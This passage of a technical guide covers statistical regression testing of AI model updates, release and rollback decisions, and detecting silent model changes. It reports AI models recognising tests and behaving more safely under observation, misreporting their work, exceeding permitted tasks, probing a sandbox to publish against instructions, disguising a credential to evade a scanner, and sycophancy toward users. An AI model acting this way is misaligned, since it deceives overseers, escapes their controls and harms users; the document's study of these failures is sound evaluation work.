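Each version answered each prompt once, so part of the difference between A and B comes from randomness in the answers. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Repeating each prompt and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

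Miller gives an example where randomness in the answers causes two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds. If the same proportions held for A and B, four answers per prompt would reduce the number of prompts needed for the 2-point margin from 1,280 to 640. But each version would have to produce 2,560 answers instead of 1,280, so repeating prompts makes most sense when good new ones are hard to write.

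Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to show a significant difference in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 in a paired one. If the tester also averages over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Lowering the temperature to make answers less random is not a good substitute for averaging, because it changes the model's behaviour, and Miller shows that it can even increase the variation between questions.

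Testers must not count repeated answers to the same question as separate questions. The auditor recorded 1,200 answers from version B, three to each of 400 health questions, and 89.0% of the answers were correct. The standard error would be 0.9 percentage points if all the answers were independent, but 1.6 points if the three answers to each question always agreed, because there would in effect be only 400 trials. The auditor can find the right figure by averaging the three scores for each question and calculating the standard error from the 400 averages.

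Treating related prompts as independent also understates the standard error. Many test sets contain several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages. In Miller's analysis of Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote each question six ways and found that the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

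If the 1,000 prompts for A and B consisted of 200 situations in five wordings each, and this tripled the variance, the 95% interval would widen to between −4.2 and +1.2 points. The 2-point margin would then require about 3,800 prompts. Adding more wordings of the same situations would help little, so the developer should write new situations.

### Failures too rare to appear

A test can also be too small to catch a failure. Suppose B gives no instructions for making a weapon in 1,000 trials. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result, so the test is compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 0.3%. When no failures appear in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. To show that failures occur less than once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without one.

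Comparing two low failure rates is even harder. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A paired test doesn't solve the problem. If model B fails on five prompts that model A handled safely and fixes none of A's failures, the exact McNemar test still gives a *p*-value of 0.06.

For severe harms, the developer should investigate each failure as soon as it appears, even if the difference between versions is not statistically significant. It can also find more failures by testing where they are likely, for example with new jailbreaks or long conversations. The failure rate on these tests does not represent ordinary use, but the developer can still compare A and B on the same difficult prompts.

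### When there are forty tests

A regression suite usually contains many tests, and each additional test makes a false alarm more likely. If B is exactly as good as A on 40 independent tests, and the developer treats every *p*-value below 5% as a regression, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 87%. The average number of false alarms is two.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 40 tests each *p*-value must be below 0.125%. Holm's method applies that limit only to the smallest *p*-value, then 5%/39 to the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies Holm's method to 40 McNemar tests.

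Correcting for the number of tests makes real regressions harder to detect. With the significance threshold at 0.125%, a test needs about twice as many prompts to keep 80% power. Another option is to screen with the full suite, then use new prompts to repeat any test that raises an alarm. On average, 40 tests would produce two false alarms, and repeating those tests would reduce that number to 0.1.

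Zhang and colleagues show that non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple testing when B has to pass every one, because a model with one unacceptable loss still has to pass the test for that loss. But this requirement can reject good models. If each of 40 independent tests has 80% power, even a model identical to A would pass them all only about once in 7,500 attempts. For an 80% chance of passing them all at a 2-point margin, each test would need about 3,300 prompts. It is more realistic to agree on a few decisive tests with strict margins and use the others for screening.

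A developer that tries several candidates on the same data also risks passing one by luck. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the limit allowed. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. With a correction, this fell to 3.0%. Likewise, if B fails and the developer adjusts it until it passes the same 1,000 prompts, the final score is no longer fair evidence, and the parties need new prompts.

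### Equal averages and different answers

Even if A and B had both scored 950, they could have failed on different prompts. The drift statistic of Abbas and colleagues, the share of requests on which two versions decide differently, measures such changes. In symbols, it is

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>B</sub>(*x*)],

where Pr stands for probability and *g*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, that A produces for a request *x*. Suppose that A and B each decline 100 of 1,000 requests, but not a single request is on both lists. The refusal rate is 10% for both versions, yet *D* is 20%. A hundred requests that used to work now fail, and a hundred that A declined now get through. Depending on what those requests are, either change could be serious.

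If the outcome types are "safe" and "unsafe", *D* for the original test is 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%, although the average fell by only 1.5 points. *D* counts every change, while McNemar's test checks whether the changes tend to go in one direction.

Some of that drift would appear even if nothing had changed. Kaplan reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18.

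The developer should therefore run A twice and calculate the drift between the two runs. If their outcomes differ on 6% of prompts, a drift of 6.5% between A and B is unremarkable. If they differ on only 1%, the update has probably changed many individual outcomes. Kaplan calls comparing a model with itself a null test. In his null tests, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points on a set of 180 prompts, and the differences averaged nearly zero over 40 model configurations.

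Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can also hide a regression. Kaplan trained a small open model on harmful medical advice and first tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which showed no clear change. But the model's score for turning down resources and powers it did not need fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan repeated this part with new questions, the score fell by 12 points, still well beyond what chance would explain. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher follows up the largest of several effects. Developers should publish separate scores for important behaviours and decide beforehand which ones count.

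### Graders, servers and settings

A larger sample cannot correct a difference that comes from the test itself. Suppose that versions A and B each give 65 unsafe answers out of 1,000. We test A with an AI grader that recognises 77% of unsafe answers, so it finds 50. We test B with a better grader, which finds all 65. A scores 950 and B scores 935, as in the example, even though they are equally safe. The 77% is realistic because Kaplan's grader recognised that share of known harmful medical answers.

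The developer can avoid this by having one grader mark both versions' answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. Kaplan argues that the grader then doesn't have to be perfect, because its errors affect both versions and cancel out. They may not cancel fully if the update changes something the grader is sensitive to. For example, a grader that tends to miss the absence of a warning would score version B too high, because B gives shorter answers. People can check this with little effort by reading both answers to the 65 prompts on which the results differ. They should also read a sample of the answers to the other prompts, in case the grader missed the same fault in both versions.

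Differences between servers can be as large as the effect being measured. Kaplan's readings for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, twice the gap between A and B. Two versions should therefore run at the same time and on the same servers. They should also run in the same harness, because changing the harness alone altered METR's estimate for o3.

A test setting can also hide a real difference. Kaplan trained the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. He then measured how often the model turned down unnecessary resources and powers, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the two differed by 1.2 points, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the harmful training lowered the score by 30 points. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. The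 study covers only two small models and deliberate training on bad advice, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary updates. Still, if customers can switch reasoning off, a comparison made only with it on is poor evidence of how the model will behave for them.

How evaluators treat unfinished answers also matters. Kaplan's trained models often ran out of tokens before they answered, and he discarded those attempts and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change. Both versions of the model need the same rule for missing answers, and the results should include the number missing.

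### Models that recognise tests

Suppose B recognises half the prompts as tests and answers all of those safely, but gives unsafe answers to 8% of the rest. It would score 96% and look safer than A. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, 8% of its answers to similar requests would be unsafe.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a before-and-after comparison in which this may have happened. OpenAI and Apollo Research wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its developer's intentions while pursuing other goals. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for a task. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 simulated settings, which other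 researchers had built independently of the training material.

After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Drops this large are very unlikely to be random variation. But on a separate set of conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

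Test awareness may be one reason covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they inserted them. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, but it does not show how much of the fall came from awareness and how much from a real change in the model.

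Awareness also rose during ordinary capabilities training, so an update unrelated to safety could raise a model's safety scores. The improvement itself may not last through later updates. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, further training that rewarded only performance made covert actions more common again.

Later work shows that newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked them which came from tests. It scored the models on how reliably they rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure whether models can recognise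 a test when asked, and models may not think about it, or act on it, unprompted.

Evidence on behaviour is less complete. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of tests. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models that mention a test often behave more safely. It also summarises work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who suggest that what a model learns about tests in training may make it safer even if it never mentions them.

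Kaplan found no sign of this effect in his results. The models did not drift less on questions that looked more like tests, but all his questions looked fairly test-like, and he had no real conversations for comparison. The harmful training in his study also gave the models no particular reason to hide anything.

Counting how often each version mentions being tested is an easy first check, but it gives only a minimum for how often the version recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports such mentions in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, and the model may have recognised the test in other transcripts without mentioning it. If version B mentions being tested much more often than version A, the auditor should be suspicious of an improvement in B's safety score.

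A better check is to run both versions on prompts from real use, with the users' permission and private details removed, and see whether they differ by as much as they did on the artificial prompts. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did. These checks may not be enough to reach a conclusion. Kaplan notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

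## Deciding to release, hold back or roll back

The result for version B is inconclusive because the test was too small to show that its loss in safety was under the agreed 2 points. The developer can run more prompts, repair B, offer it to a small group of users or keep A for now. The choice depends on what each test is for and who has the authority to stop a release, and the developer should settle both before anyone sees the results.

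### Tests that block and tests that inform

If a candidate fails a blocking test, the developer can't release it until engineers repair the fault or a named person approves an exception. Other tests are advisory, so whoever decides on the release considers a poor score along with everything else they know about the candidate. Most tests have to be advisory because even a good candidate would rarely pass forty blocking tests, but people can easily overrule an advisory test when a launch date is close.

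A developer can decide to release a model despite a bad test result, as OpenAI did with its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol. In long conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke bad answers, the updated model did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI noted that an online trial had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The updated model also fell short of the earlier one on sexual content, where OpenAI relied on an extra filter to keep graphic material from users.

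The online trial deserves some weight because the simulated conversations, which OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, do not represent ordinary use. But few conversations concern self-harm, so a small trial may include too few to reveal an increase. Readers would need to know how many the trial included to judge how reassuring it was.

### Who decides and who can object

Outsiders know little about who makes these decisions. Three months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) still listed as open questions how the company had approved the update, who had authorised its release and what scores the update had needed to reach.

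The people who built a candidate usually want to see it released, so someone else should also be able to stop it. For version B, the head of the product might propose the release and the head of safety might have the power to refuse it. A senior executive could overrule a refusal, but only with a signed explanation. Even without a veto, the outside auditor could have the right to object in writing before the release and receive a written answer. Testers' objections should go into the file in their own words, because a summary such as "feedback was mostly positive" would hide a serious objection.

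Users can object to a change only after it is released. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026, its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic thought the tradeoff was worthwhile and told users about it in the product, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change. The tests had measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users.

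### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's brief describes a user who reported giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

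OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. The model's weights may not have been the only cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that affected behaviour in unintended ways.

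The candidate went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it covered | What OpenAI learned about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it felt | Some thought its behaviour slightly off; some worried more about tone and style |
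| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users, compared with everyone else | These users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, and nobody had specifically told the hands-on testers to look for it.

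Some testers had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment.

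A good score on one measure can't resolve a concern about something it doesn't measure, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that one update in ten makes a model much more sycophantic, and that testers sense something wrong with 60% of those updates and 15% of the others. If testers sense something wrong, the probability that the update is sycophantic rises from 10% to 31%. Good scores in mathematics and coding should not lower it, because a sycophantic model can do just as well on them. High ratings from users could even raise it. If users like 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others, a successful user trial raises the probability from 31% to 40%.

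A developer can't cancel every release that makes a tester uneasy, but it could postpone the release for a few days and test the concern. The testers would supply examples of what bothered them, colleagues would write a hundred or so similar prompts, and reviewers would compare the old and new versions' answers without knowing which was which. If the reviewers saw no difference, the release could go ahead. In April 2025, this would have taken OpenAI less time than the rollback and the investigation that followed.

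### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch. Problems such as deception, invented facts or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

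There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI became more open about updates. On 27 October 2025, more than three weeks after updating ChatGPT's default model, it published an addendum about the change. OpenAI had developed the update with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that it had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. By August 2026 the company was faster, and it disclosed the worse self-harm result in its card for GPT-5.6 on the day of the release.

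OpenAI also disclosed losses in performance on the day it updated GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, as promised, but did not treat them as a reason to hold back the update. Besides the rise in factual errors, the model's score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, Infobae reports. The new score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was about as uncertain, the fall was 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it was probably not due to chance.

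The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. The Luna update was partly meant to make the model less flattering, but according to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results on flattery. Eighteen months after the GPT-4o incident, readers of the note could not tell whether the new version flattered people less, or by how much. In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its original fixes for GPT-4o and had not arranged independent verification.

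### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block its release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

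The same model was better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. But it could also press on without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A single average score for work quality could have hidden this trade-off, since greater persistence might have offset the loss of restraint.

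OpenAI announced that it was pausing the release of GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after another of its models got around network restrictions during training on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the incident did not involve Astra, so the decision seems to have rested on Astra's own test results.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The system card passages quoted by thezvi describe it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests that OpenAI now tests for this separately. Jain's published remarks about GPT-6.1 included no scores or threshold, so outsiders can't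 tell how much better GPT-6.2 is at reporting its work, or how bad a result has to be to stop a release. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which makes their similar alignment scores less reassuring.

### Small trials, stages and a plan for going back

A small trial can reveal problems that tests missed, but only if it is large and long enough. Suppose the assistant in the invented example handles 10 million conversations a day and the developer gives version B to 1% of users, who have about 100,000 of those conversations. If B causes a certain serious failure once in 100,000 conversations, there is a 95% chance of at least one case within three days. If users report only one case in 20, it takes 60 days for the developer to have the same chance of receiving a report, or six days if 10% of users have B.

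Some faults also take time to develop. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback about GPT-4o and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial should therefore keep each user on the same version throughout. If the software chose a version for each request, users would switch between versions, and any effect that built up over weeks would be spread across both groups.

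The developer should write down in advance what would make it go back. Once B is in use, somebody can always suggest waiting another day for better data. A plan for B could look like this, with limits that are only illustrative:

| Stage | Continue if | Return to A if |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only, one week | B has passed the safety test on new prompts, and someone has answered every concern raised by testers | Anyone confirms a severe failure |
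| 1% of users, ten days | Reviewers find no new kind of failure in sampled conversations | Complaints about unsafe advice reach twice the rate among A's users, with at least 20 complaints |
| 10% of users, two weeks | Unsafe advice stays within the agreed margin | The same limit on complaints, or one severe failure that filters cannot stop |
| Everyone | Monitoring continues for another month | The same conditions as at 10% |

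Any engineer on duty should be able to return everyone to A without calling a meeting, because problems also occur outside working hours. Releasing B again should require the full approval process.

Developers can also release changes in stages when they look like routine maintenance. After the Claude Code problems of 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the product less intelligent, along with "soak periods", in which the change runs for some time before it reaches more people.

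### Faults that leave the weights alone

The three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 were all in the serving software. The weights had not changed, so rerunning the original tests on the model alone in a working setup would not have revealed them.

Anthropic introduced the routing fault on 5 August. It affected only a small share of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but Anthropic found that about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platform and Google's by 16 September, and to Amazon's by 18 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident record, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.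 An auditor who relied on that date alone could have started treating answers from Amazon's service as unaffected slightly too early.

A faulty setting introduced on 25 August on one type of chip caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The remaining fault was harder to find. Before Claude chooses a word, the software selects the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this step, which returned completely wrong results in certain conditions. A workaround written in December 2024 for a related rounding problem had been hiding the fault. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Errors then appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging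 tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, hand checks and canary groups all missed the faults. The company blamed noisy tests and its privacy rules, which kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers. Faults are also harder to detect when they affect few requests. A fault that lowers accuracy by 30 points on 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by only 0.24 points, which an ordinary regression suite would not detect. When 16% of requests are affected, the overall score falls by 4.8 points, but by then many users have noticed. Anthropic therefore developed tests to tell working software from broken software, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

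These measures did not prevent the three Claude Code problems of 2026, which came from the product around the model, not from its weights. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same build as the public.

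### When rolling back is risky

Going back to an old version is usually safer than keeping a faulty new one, but it is still a change to a deployed system. OpenAI took a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The restored model also lacked any improvements the update had made. If version B closed a dangerous loophole in version A, returning to A would reopen it, perhaps after attackers had learned about it.

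The old software may have faults of its own. Anthropic's old word selection code relied on a workaround for a known rounding error. Restoring that code made sense because the new fault was worse, but Anthropic still had to fix the underlying problem. It rolled back Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports matched the same fault. It then rolled back Sonnet 4, although engineers had failed to reproduce the fault there. That was reasonable because the rollback had little downside and a hidden fault could have kept harming answers.

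Editing the system prompt is quicker than restoring old weights, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. But it creates a combination of prompt and model that nobody has tested, and one extra line in the prompt made Claude Code worse. Developers should rely on a prompt edit only for the few hours they need to prepare the full rollback.

To keep a rollback possible, the developer in the example should keep A running on some servers, with its original system prompt and filters, until B's monitoring period ends. It should also practise switching back to A before releasing B to the public. If it has added a safeguard since A's release, it needs to check that the safeguard works with A too. If A has become too dangerous to restore, the developer can switch off the affected feature or limit who may use it.

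### Turning an incident into a test

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use before any public release. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the model's persistence led to failures that the company's tests had not covered.

In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model, the subject of a public contest, and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results to the public website GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then used the weakness to publish its work. Earlier models had given up at that point.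 In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program was running, so the scanner never received the whole credential.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that followed whole sessions instead of judging each action alone. The monitor could stop a session and alert the user. To check these safeguards, the company recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

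This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the severity judgements itself. One of the misses it rated low-severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. An outside auditor might have rated that differently. Replays are also imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the model may act differently each time and engineers cannot reconstruct the original setting exactly. If the model behaves well in a replay, nobody learns whether the monitor would have caught the original action, so each case needs several runs.

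Anthropic used a similar method on a software fault. It ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused Claude Code to forget its reasoning. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving the reviewer access to more of its code.

A test based on an incident loses much of its value if the developer also trains the model on that incident. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had created after training, and how one of them related to the training and the attack. OpenAI added that an absence of observed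 failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The caution was justified. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others depend on. The attacks were simulated, and the test setting differed from OpenAI's. A model can apparently learn to avoid one kind of overreach and still commit another more often than its predecessor.

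When a developer adds an incident to the regression suite, it should keep the original case unchanged and write variants with other goals, tools and wording. It should keep some variants out of training and give the enlarged suite a new version number. Before relying on the new test, the developer should run it on the model version that caused the incident. If that version passes, the test does not detect the fault.

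## Checking from outside that the tested model is the one being served

A developer can look up which version its own servers are running, but a business customer, and often an outside auditor, sees only an API that accepts a model name and a prompt and returns text. If the auditor tests version B in early November and the provider changes the system behind that name on November 20, the test result describes a system that customers no longer receive. The API's responses may not reveal the change. Hashes and hardware attestation could confirm which model is being served, but both need the provider's cooperation, so outsiders usually have only the responses to go on.

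### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In one task, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

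Those figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A model that calls every number prime would score 100% on that test. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* therefore added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence the model had lost an ability.

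The revised study has 500 primes and 500 composites, so the objection about the choice of numbers no longer applies to the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. But the distinction between behaviour and ability still matters. The June version called nearly every number composite, which earns about 50% on a balanced test. Its answers averaged four characters, down from 638 in March, because it no longer reasoned step by step when asked. The March version scored only 59.6% when it wasn't asked to reason step by step, so most of its lead came from following that instruction.

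The March version recognised about 70% of the composites in the revised test, so it was not simply guessing "prime" there. The critique had used harder composites, with no factor below 30. A model can seem to be guessing on one set of numbers and fairly competent on another, which is a good reason not to judge an update by a single task.

The study shows how much two snapshots of a model can differ. Chishti and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model changed without a new version, but OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate snapshots. A customer whose alias moved from one to the other would still have experienced the difference as a silent change, and it would have mattered little to them whether the model's behaviour or its ability had changed. The June version also made more formatting mistakes in code, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to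 10%.

### Comparing scores and comparing samples

The most obvious way to detect a silent change is to run the same benchmark at regular intervals. This needs only the model's text answers and a list of correct ones, and a lower score suggests that something got worse. But it takes many questions, and the cost adds up. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

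A benchmark also discards most of what is in an answer, since it records only whether the answer was right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, using what statisticians call a two-sample test. The method works as follows:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects about ten continuations of each prompt from the API, and as many from a trusted reference at the same settings.
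3. A program lines up pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. It does this for pairs within each sample and for pairs that take one text from each.
4. The program mixes the two samples at random many times and repeats the calculation, to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

If *S*<sub>RR</sub> is the average similarity within the reference sample, *S*<sub>AA</sub> the average within the API sample and *S*<sub>RA</sub> the average between them, the difference is

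*D* = *S*<sub>RR</sub> + *S*<sub>AA</sub> − 2*S*<sub>RA</sub>.

When the API and the reference serve the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. If pairs of texts match in 12 places on average within each sample but in only 9 between the two samples, *D* is 6.

In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and watermarked ones (whose text carries hidden statistical patterns that mark it as machine-made). It detected retraining on 1,000 examples more than half the time. It detected every switch to a model from another family and about three quarters of switches between closely related Llama models. It was much less likely to detect rounding of the weights from 32 bits to 16.

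Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, even though the test accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

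The method requires a reference that the tester trusts. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the tester can run a copy. With a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the reference has to come from the developer's own API or from answers saved earlier. A related test by Zhu and colleagues can't be used on closed models because it requires a local copy. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the test takes one answer from the API and about 100 from the copy, then checks where the API's words rank among the probabilities that the copy assigns.

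### The probability of a single token

Some APIs return the text along with the 5 to 20 most probable candidates for each token and the logarithm of each candidate's probability. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, so it should shift these numbers even on a prompt unrelated to the change.

Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The numbers fluctuate between identical requests, partly because of the batching effects that Thinking Machines found, so the method compares averages. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the average log-probability of token *i* in one period and *b<sub>i</sub>* its average in another, then for *k* tokens the difference is

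*S* = (|*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*a<sub>k</sub>* − *b<sub>k</sub>*|)/*k*.

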